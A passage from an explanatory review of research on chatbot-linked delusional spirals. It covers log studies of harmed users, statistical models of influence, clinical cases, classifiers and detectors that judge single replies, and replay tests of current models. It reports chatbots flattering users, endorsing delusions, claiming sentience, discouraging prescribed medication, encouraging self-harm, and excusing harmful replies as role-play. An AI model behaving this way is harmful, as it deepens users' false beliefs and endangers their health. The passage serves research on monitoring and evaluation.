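More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained at least one form of sycophancy. Much of it was mild and resembled what a good teacher does, with 65 per cent of messages offering praise or encouragement and 36 per cent restating what the user had just written. But Moore and colleagues noticed that the chatbots often combined the two, restating an idea in grander terms and then telling the user how special it was. A user who accepts the restatement starts the next turn from a slightly bigger claim. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out this kind of escalation.

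The messages that existing safeguards are designed to detect were rare. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of their roughly 181,000 messages, while about 400 times as many messages endorsed a delusion. In response to users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged them or referred users to outside help in only 56.4 per cent of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. But the delusion labels also came from single messages, read with a little context, so a classifier for delusions would have had tens of thousands of chances to detect these spirals. The logs are therefore stronger evidence that safeguards targeted the wrong content than that spirals could not be detected from single messages.

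Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and several users had hundreds of conversations over a year or more. A safeguard that starts afresh with each conversation would lose this history, but the user can carry it over. One participant asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. However, conversations of 14 messages or fewer contain less than a tenth of all the messages, and the longest conversation had 5,067, so a monitor that had access to only one conversation at a time would still have many messages to examine.

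Longer conversations also contained more talk of relationships. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the conversation went on for over 50 per cent longer. The calculation holds constant how far through a conversation each message comes, so these results mainly mean that such messages cluster in long conversations. They don't show that romance keeps people talking, because people who talk to a chatbot for a long time may become attached to it. But once a user had expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would reciprocate within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual.

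All 19 people volunteered because they believed chatbots had harmed them, and the study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The logs can therefore show what happens in a spiral, but not how common spirals are or which features distinguish them from harmless conversations, which may contain the same praise. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes, which describe delusional logs, cannot be used to identify them. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the chats. The 12 per cent with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions, but were too few for a reliable comparison. To test other models, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, an evaluation that uses context from real transcripts.

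### How influence accumulates

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to study how user and chatbot affect each other. They reduced each message to a yes or no, according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and fitted a statistical model that predicts each answer from the messages before it. The model has four pathways: the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages. For each pathway it keeps a running total of influence, *z*, which rises with every delusional message and then decays:

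*z*ₜ = *d* × (*z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ)

Here *t* counts messages from the speaker whose behaviour the model predicts, and *u*ₜ is the number of new delusional messages since that speaker's previous message. The fraction of influence that remains after each turn is *d*, which Mehta and colleagues write as e to the power of −λ, where λ is the decay rate. The model multiplies *z* by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion.

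For the chatbot's influence on its own later replies, *d* is about 0.76, so a single delusional reply adds 0.76 to *z* at the next reply, 0.58 at the one after and 0.44 at the third. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in one reply out of ten, almost all of the influence fades before the next such reply, and *z* never exceeds 0.81. If it endorses one in every reply, the contributions accumulate and *z* climbs towards 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or about 3.2.

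The fitted averages turn these totals into probabilities. When neither side has recently endorsed a delusion, the chatbot has a 7 per cent chance of doing so in its next reply. One delusional reply of its own raises the chance to about one in six, and a long run of them raises it to about 80 per cent, even with no encouragement from the user. After such a run, one ordinary reply lowers the chance to about 60 per cent, and a second lowers it to 43 per cent. If the user then endorses the delusion again, the chance rises to 72 per cent.

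The next table compares the four pathways. The first column of figures is calculated from the fitted strengths and decay rates. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half.

| Pathway | Effect of one delusional message on the odds of another in the next message on that pathway | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
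| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later replies | × 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users' influence on the chatbot starts out stronger than the chatbot's influence on them, but it fades faster, and by the third message the chatbot's influence is larger. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies is by far the largest in total, because it fades slowly and because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did. They may have endorsed more partly because their replies were longer, which left more room for delusional statements. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

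If this account is right, chatbots need to be able to recover after a bad reply, and a test that checks only for the first bad reply would not measure that ability. Turn-level checks would also matter more than they might seem to, because replacing one delusional reply early on would remove it from the text the chatbot uses to write every later reply.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots influenced the users at all by comparing their two-way model with a one-way version, in which the chatbot responds to the user's delusions but has no effect on them. The two-way model fitted much better (likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom), a result that chance alone would almost never produce. But with some 390,000 messages, even a small effect can pass such a test, and this one is modest. For an average user with no recent delusional messages, one delusional reply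 from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will endorse a delusion from 4.8 to 7.9 per cent.

The timescale is also short. The chatbot's "longer-lasting" influence on users has a half-life of less than one turn. Runs of high influence last longer because messages add up, but even on the chatbot's own pathway the researchers could detect them only up to 17 replies later. The model also resets every total to zero at the start of a new conversation, so it cannot represent a conviction that a user carries over from an earlier one. It therefore largely fails to capture how a belief like Brooks's grows over three weeks.

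### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Mehta and colleagues tested for Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding its past to the other's own past improves predictions of the other's future. A cause has to come before its effect, so finding no such pattern would have counted against a feedback loop. But finding the pattern does not prove influence, because something else may be causing both.

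The topic of conversation could produce this dependence. The model sets a baseline rate of delusional messages for each person but not for each conversation, so a person's chat about the chatbot's secret consciousness starts with the same expected rate as their chat about a recipe. If a user stays on a delusional topic for fifty messages, the user's and chatbot's messages will predict each other even if neither is persuading the other. The labelling may add to the effect, since the language model that labelled each message also read the three before it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes could produce the dependence, and that their labels record what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it.

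A controlled experiment would avoid these problems, but researchers cannot ethically try to induce delusions. The closest alternative is a harmless task such as Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which a chatbot's confirming examples made people more confident in a wrong answer. That result supports the first step of the causal explanation, though a wrong guess about a number sequence is very different from a delusion.

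Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, offer a competing explanation for the reported cases. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions, for example by believing that radio or television was sending messages to them personally. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who had the impression that social media platforms or smartphones, which also hold no conversation, were reading their thoughts. By analogy, a chatbot might supply the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

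People who are already becoming unwell may also turn to chatbots. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later, he had improved little and had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI system. Someone who saw only his chat logs could easily have thought that the heavy chatbot use came before the psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which makes the condition worse.

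The 19 logs are compatible with this reading. In 15 of them, Moore and colleagues' model labelled at least five messages as the user reporting that they had a mental disorder or believed they had one. The raters confirmed only six of the ten such labels they checked, and the study had no official diagnoses. Still, many of the participants may have been vulnerable before their spirals began.

The comparison with radio and television is weaker in one respect, because chatbots reply to the user. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) argue in *Characterizing the spiral* that chatbots may help construct a delusion by mirroring the user's language, generating endless personalised material and validating ideas without testing them against reality. They present this as a research framework, not an established mechanism. Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity may change the risk, so the two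 sides disagree more about how much of the illness to attribute to chatbots than about whether chatbots can worsen it.

A case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) shows how difficult this is to work out, even with a transcript and a full clinical assessment. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He started by asking about magic mushrooms, then moved on to leaving his job for a career in music. When he later asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". He also asked whether he had created a parallel universe.

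ChatGPT also gave him some sound advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. A reviewer who sampled those replies would have found little to object to. But when he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding", and suggested that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed.

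He declined the drug and said a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. His psychotic symptoms subsided over the following weeks. In a statement for the case report, he wrote that he had come to feel attached to the chatbot and had started ignoring his family, friends and doctors. When he gave a different model the same prompt, it suggested that he speak to a doctor.

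Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the illness and consider any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Sleep loss, gambling debts and a bereavement may also have contributed, and the patient's recovery coincided with treatment and abstinence as well as less chatbot use. The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is stronger, because he refused a treatment and named the chatbot's advice as an influence. A chatbot may therefore interfere with the treatment of an illness it did not start.

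Larger collections of cases give a mixed picture of people's earlier mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project. About 32 per cent mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 45 per cent suggested that a new one had begun. The 32 per cent figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 55 per cent had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8 per cent had a psychotic disorder.

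In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That fits the April release of the overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But chatbot use was also growing, and the project began collecting reports in August, when people would have easily remembered harms from that spring and summer. Morrin and colleagues say the data cannot establish cause or prevalence.

In hospital records, chatbots appear to worsen existing illness more often than they start a new one. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a US medical centre. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18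 of them and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. The existing symptoms may often have been recent, though, because 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned only neutral uses of AI, such as looking up recipes.

Bergson and colleagues also had a category for cases in which a harmful story develops through repeated dialogue with the chatbot, which is the closest match to a delusional spiral. None of the 28 patients fell into it. However, the search covered only people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which would exclude someone like Brooks. The researchers also had only clinicians' notes, not the chat logs, where a story that developed over hundreds of messages would be much easier to see.

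## How much can a check on single messages detect?

Single messages from a delusional spiral can contain many warning signs. In October 2025 Adler ran automatic classifiers that OpenAI had already built on a sample of 200 messages from Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. The classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 per cent as affirming his uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Almost any single reply would have shown this flattery to someone who had not read the full three weeks of chat.

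### The classifiers OpenAI already had

OpenAI built these classifiers for a joint study with MIT on how ChatGPT affects emotional well-being. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes each one as a language model that answers a question, such as whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name. The model receives some earlier messages for context but is instructed to classify only the last one.

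The first set had 25 classifiers. Five screened whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 ran only if a related screen was positive. A conversation about number theory might not have triggered any of the screens. Neither of Adler's two labels is in this set, so they presumably come from an expanded set of 53, which had no screening stage.

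Phang and colleagues wanted to describe patterns across many users and did not expect high precision on individual conversations. They usually counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier, which exaggerates the rate in long chats. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a hundred, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a conversation of 500 messages has more than a 99 per cent chance. They also tried a correction that estimates how often a small random sample of a conversation's messages would include a flagged one. Adler's figures avoid the problem because they are shares of messages.

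OpenAI could therefore measure flattery, but flattery was not one of its harm categories. Landymore found no public sign that the company was using the classifiers to protect users. When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied, without mentioning the classifiers, that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

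Adler's figures do not establish that the classifiers could have distinguished Brooks's conversation from a harmless one. That would require matching figures for ordinary conversations from the same month, because ChatGPT may have been flattering many users in May 2025. A label that fits 85 per cent of replies is also little help in finding where a conversation went wrong.

A classifier can also look for delusional content directly. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a small one on Reddit posts, labelling each post by the forum it came from. On posts held back for testing, the classifier found 88 per cent of the delusion-related ones, and its average accuracy across delusion-related and other posts was 93 per cent. But when two people labelled 100 of the posts by hand, their labels matched the forum-based ones only 80 per cent of the time, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise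 the style of certain forums.

### Measuring risk instead of harm

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test of single-reply checks. They start from the view that a company cannot observe psychological harm in its chat logs. Whether an affectionate reply harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, and the logs don't reliably record those circumstances or what happened to the person afterwards. But the company can observe everything the chatbot writes and can change its behavior.

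The researchers therefore look for behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, without judging whether a particular user has been harmed. This separates the choice of which behaviours deserve attention, which is partly a value judgement, from the question of whether a detector can find them. The detectors label only the chatbot's replies, which limits how much of the user's writing a company has to process.

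Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours:

| Behaviour | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | "I want to keep existing" | Discussing theories of consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Childhood memories, a sister, a career | A story with a clear fictional frame |
| Claiming a body | "I am sitting next to you" | Describing the hardware it runs on |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
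| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging the replacement of people | Presenting itself as better than friends or professionals | Noting that it can complement them |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Instructions for secretly tracking someone | General advice about privacy |

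To qualify for the list, a behaviour had to plausibly lead to harm, be defined narrowly enough for people to apply the definition reliably, and be visible in a single reply. The list does not include affirming a false belief. The closest item is the promise of unconditional agreement, but it covers only an open-ended commitment to agree in future. Like OpenAI's thirteen moderation labels, the list would miss ChatGPT's praise for Brooks's theory.

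This gap is serious for detecting belief distortion, but it is understandable, because judging praise for a theory requires some idea of whether the theory is any good, while anyone can recognise a chatbot's claim to have feelings. The people who checked labels in the 19 harmed users' logs encountered the same difference. The behaviours that single-message checks detect most reliably may not be the ones that contribute most to a false belief.

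### How well the detectors work

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so Akpinar and colleagues generated their own. For each behaviour, a software tool produced 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios of up to six turns, all designed to elicit that behaviour from a chatbot. They ran these mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 47,062 replies. A language model, usually GPT-5.4.2, then labelled the replies for all eight behaviours, with three votes on each label. Only 2.7 per cent of the 373,873 labels were positive, partly because each prompt targeted one of the eight behaviours. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4 per cent of them.

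The best detector has two stages. In the first, a language model converts a reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model uses those numbers to estimate how likely each behaviour is. The researchers set a low threshold at this stage to catch at least 90 per cent of real cases, accepting many false alarms. An LLM judge then examines only the behaviours that passed the threshold, and the system flags those the judge confirms. The first stage reduced calls to the judge, the expensive part, by 73 per cent on the test replies and by 97 per cent on general chat.

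The next table compares this system with three simpler detectors. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. Both are averaged over the eight behaviours and measured on replies that a person had labelled. The last two columns show the share of replies in which each detector flagged at least one behaviour. One column covers replies in chats by people who reported delusions and psychological harm, and the other covers replies in WildChat, a large public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

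| Detector | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged, harmed users | Replies flagged, general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Small neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 32.7% | 3.8% |
| LLM judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| Two-stage system | 0.86 | 0.76 | 14.9% | 1.5% |

All four detectors flagged far more replies in the harmed users' logs, and the two-stage system flagged about ten times as many. The difference is large for tools that judge one reply at a time and were not designed to find delusions.

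The general-chat figure for the two-stage system is puzzling, though. The system flags only what the judge also flags, so it should never flag more than the judge does alone, yet it flagged almost four times as many WildChat replies. The paper doesn't explain this, and although the judge's votes vary a little from run to run, that seems unlikely to account for so large a difference. If the true figure is nearer 0.4 per cent, the rates for the two kinds of chat differ more than tenfold.

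Precision also depends on the text being checked. The researchers deliberately included many positive examples in the test set, which raises the share of correct flags. On a small public set of replies from harmed users' chats, a person confirmed 96.6 per cent of the two-stage system's flags. On excerpts that Reddit users posted from the companion chatbot Replika, estimated precision was 76.3 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

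The Replika excerpts also show why one reply can be hard to judge. The LLM judge flagged 26.7 per cent of them as claims to have a body, and most of these contained actions between asterisks, the usual way to mark them in role-play. Akpinar and colleagues could not tell whether the judge was right or was taking fiction literally. The answer depends partly on the user, because one person may read a line about holding hands as part of a game while another takes it as proof that someone is there.

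### What one flag implies about the user

When a detector flags one reply, the probability that the user is in a spiral depends heavily on the base rate of spirals. Nobody has measured that rate. For a related condition, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania.

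For a rough calculation, suppose that figure, 0.07 per cent, is the share of users in a spiral, and that a flag is ten times as likely in a spiral as elsewhere, which is about the ratio found with the two-stage system. Before a flag, the odds that a user is in a spiral are about 1 to 1,430. By Bayes' rule, the flag multiplies those odds by ten, to about 1 to 143, so the probability that a flagged user is in a spiral is about 0.7 per cent.

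ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.07 per cent of 900 million is 630,000. If OpenAI checked one reply to each user, a check with the two-stage system's rates would flag about 94,000 of the replies to those 630,000 people and 13.5 million of the replies to everyone else. A user with a single flag would be more likely than not to be in a spiral only if flags were over 1,400 times as likely in a spiral as elsewhere.

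Detection is even harder in individual messages. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Reddit classifier's accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flags roughly 2 per cent of ordinary posts. If it performed equally well on chat messages, about one flag in 230 would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

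The calculation is only illustrative, because its inputs come from different sources and measure different things. OpenAI's estimate covers psychiatric emergencies, some of which involve no spiral, and it would miss people in spirals who never appear to be in an emergency, perhaps including Brooks. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Adler has cautioned that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them, according to an article from Santa Clara University.

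*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of real chatbot conversations, and signs that such distortion had happened in 0.048 per cent. These figures are similar to OpenAI's but only weakly support them, because they count conversations rather than people. Serious cases appear to be rare by either measure.

The tenfold ratio is less reliable. The two sets of chats involve different models. Where the model is known, GPT-4o wrote most of the replies to harmed users, while WildChat contains only replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The excerpts from harmed users are also unrepresentative. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) draws them from 18 people's chats, using passages of up to 20 messages chosen because they showed the behaviours under study.

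That selection makes a large difference. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o write new replies to the same users' messages, the rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3 per cent, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original replies. They had expected the rate to fall because they had chosen the originals for being harmful. Typical replies in a spiral would probably trigger fewer flags than these excerpts did, so a single flag would be weaker evidence than it is in the calculation.

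A better detector would raise the probability. The LLM judge alone flagged 54 times as many replies in the harmed users' logs as in general chat. With that ratio instead of ten, the probability is 3.6 per cent, so more than 96 flags in 100 would still concern someone who was not in a spiral.

### What single-message checks are good for

Turn-level checks can correctly identify replies that need correcting even if they are usually wrong about whether the user is in danger. If a chatbot claims that it is lonely and asks someone not to leave, the company has good reason to correct that behaviour whoever receives the message. The relevant base rate for this purpose is how often the chatbot makes such claims, not how many of its users are in danger. A company can therefore use these checks to rewrite replies and retrain models without inferring anyone's state of mind. The error rate still matters,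 because a strict filter would spoil a lot of harmless role-play.

Single-message checks also work well for acute crises. People who show signs of planning suicide are rare too, at about 0.15 per cent of weekly users by OpenAI's estimate. But a message saying that the user intends to kill themselves tonight is very strong evidence of danger, since few people write this for any other reason, except in fiction or when quoting someone else. The same goes for a message saying that aircraft are stealing the user's thoughts. A system should respond to such messages at once, without waiting for a trend.

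A single message in a developing spiral rarely provides evidence that strong. Agreement, praise and offers to take an idea further are all common in harmless chats, so each instance changes the odds only slightly. The evidence has to come from many messages together, and turn-level detectors can supply the data. Akpinar and colleagues propose using them this way, writing that a single detection is insufficient evidence of harm but that repeated or combined detections can reveal a pattern over time.

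The researchers support the proposal with an analysis of 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval data. When a reply was flagged for a given behaviour, the next reply was more likely than an average reply to receive the same flag, from 3.6 times as likely for claims of emotion to 7.3 times for attachment reinforcement. Different behaviours also appeared together in one reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected by chance. They left out privacy violations because the detectors found too few.

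Some of this clustering was probably inevitable, because Moore and colleagues chose different excerpts to illustrate different behaviours. If a behaviour appeared in only one conversation in seven, and at random points within it, a reply that followed a flagged one would be seven times as likely to be flagged as the average reply, even though neither reply influenced the other. The analysis therefore gives little evidence that one bad reply leads to another. It is more useful as evidence that conversations differ, which is what a monitor needs. A method for adding up flags would still have to avoid treating clustered flags as independent evidence.

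Mehta and colleagues similarly argue from their own analysis that safeguards should detect and interrupt gradual escalation across turns, not only failures in single messages. The eight behaviours cover a chatbot's claims about itself and its relationship with the user, so a detector for conversations like Brooks's would also need to label agreement, claims of special importance and endorsement of unsupported beliefs. Nobody has yet established which pattern of flags predicts that a user will come to harm. Akpinar and colleagues leave that to future studies that follow users over time and assess their outcomes independently.

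## Does a model's trained caution hold up in long conversations?

A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation it can see, so the same message can get a careful answer on the first day and a reckless one on the twentieth. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

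Two months later, OpenAI reported progress. Using a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. It gives results by conversation length only for chats in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. In these, the October version of GPT-5 was safer, and its safety held up better as the chats went on. But such requests are explicit in a single message, so a model could refuse all of them, however long the chat, and still fail to notice that a user's theory about numbers had gradually become unreasonable.

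ChatGPT may have had little caution about delusions even before a conversation grew long. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored only 27 per cent on psychosis-related prompts, compared with 87 per cent on users' intent to harm themselves and 51 per cent on emotional reliance. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the tests for reliance and delusions were new. Still, OpenAI's August post describes the same weakness, which could appear in the first message. If someone who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, and might reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

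### Why caution can weaken

The way developers train for safety probably explains part of why a model's caution weakens in long conversations. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, note that safety training and testing often use isolated messages, where a model sees one crisis message and a grader scores the reply. A model trained this way gets little practice at answering an alarming message that follows four hundred friendly exchanges. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the weakening this explains, because developers rarely publish their training conversations.

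A language model also starts by learning to predict text, before developers turn it into an assistant. It learns to continue a document in keeping with what the document already contains, so if one speaker has agreed two hundred times, the most plausible continuation is more agreement. The harmed users' logs fit this account. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, the chatbot's earlier replies had far more accumulated influence on its next reply than the user's messages did.

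Once the chatbot has accepted a premise, it may also use that premise to interpret whatever comes next, including evidence against it. In DelusionEval, the test that Moore and colleagues built from those logs, a user noticed that a remembered event involving a car had never happened. This could have helped the user return to reality, but the user then wondered whether the memory was an implanted vision, and a Grok model confirmed that it was a "lovingly crafted energetic implant". In another case, a Qwen model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. It then replied in that character. Moore and colleagues found that Qwen frequently justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play, so that the replies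 no longer conflicted with its safety rules.

Researchers can measure a related change inside the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied three models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They also recorded the activations of the model behaving normally, as the helpful assistant that its developers trained. The axis is the difference between two averages:

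*v* = (mean activation as the assistant) − (mean activation across the characters)

Projecting the activations of any later reply onto *v* measures how close the model still is to its usual character. The projection stayed in its normal range during coding questions and other bounded tasks. It fell when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, both of which happen often in delusional spirals. When the researchers artificially pushed the activations far from the assistant end, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

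In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues tried clamping the activations, moving them back whenever they left the normal range along the axis. Across their tests, this made harmful or bizarre replies less common without making the models less capable.

These three models are well behind today's leading ones, and a model can presumably behave badly while keeping its usual character, for instance by being a very agreeable assistant. But the experiment suggests that the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length, since ordinary technical work did not cause the same drift. It also suggests that clamping could serve as a safeguard without requiring anyone to judge the user or the conversation. Clamping changes the model's internal state as it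 writes, though only the company that runs the model can apply it.

### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval is the most direct test of how a long conversation history affects a current model. It contains 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the harmed users' chats. For each user message in a passage, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply. An LLM judge then scores the reply for whichever of 16 behaviours the passage illustrates. The test never adds the new reply to the conversation, so for the next user message the model again receives the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies.

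The table shows how often some of the models produced four of these behaviours. A higher figure is better only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
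| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

In conversations that had already gone badly wrong, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in more than one in three replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in about one in 80. But newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so it would have seemed like one of the safest models in the group if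 judged only by its delusion scores.

Moore and colleagues then tested the effect of length on GPT-5.4 by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations before the same passages. In passages where users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time without the added messages and 41.1 per cent of the time with 350 of them. With the longer history, it also gave delusional replies more often and discouraged violence less often.

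The self-harm score covers the replies to every user message in a passage, including messages about something else, so even a perfect chatbot would not reach zero failures. The rise in failures is therefore more informative than the failure rate itself. But at most 40 passages from six people contributed to this result, and the comparison at 350 messages leaves out passages with fewer than 350 messages before them. Some of the rise could come from the longest conversations being the hardest. For delusions and for discouraging violence, the researchers also ran a version that used the same passages at every length.

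They then tried to separate length from the pattern set by earlier replies, with this regression:

*y* = *α* + *β*₁ × (*N*/100) + *β*₂ × (*p*/0.1) + error

Here *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of extra messages, and *p* is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. With *p* held constant, each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or otherwise attached replies by about 6. Each 100 extra messages also lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 points. The rates of sycophancy and helping with harm did not change detectably.

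So the model does more than copy a pattern of delusional replies. But *β*₁ does not reflect length alone, because a longer history also contains more affection, shared vocabulary and unquestioned premises, which the regression does not measure. A test that isolated length would add 350 messages on a neutral topic, such as cooking. The distinction may not matter much to a company deciding what to monitor, because the extra messages in a real spiral are never all neutral.

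The main limit of the replay design is that the user can't react to the tested model's replies. If the model tells someone that their discovery is unfounded, the next message in the replay may still thank the chatbot for confirming it. The test can therefore show whether a model recovers after bad replies, but not whether its better replies would have changed the user's mind or led them to leave for a more agreeable chatbot.

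This could bias the results in either direction. A careful model might have kept the conversation from reaching such a point, in which case the test makes it look worse than it would be in use. But the replay also leaves out memory features and the instructions that companies add to their products. Moore and colleagues suggest that these differences may help explain why GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than in the original chats, and that the test may underestimate the problem in some real products. The models may also have treated the chats as a test, since the anonymising software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual conversation.

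### Simulated users who can respond

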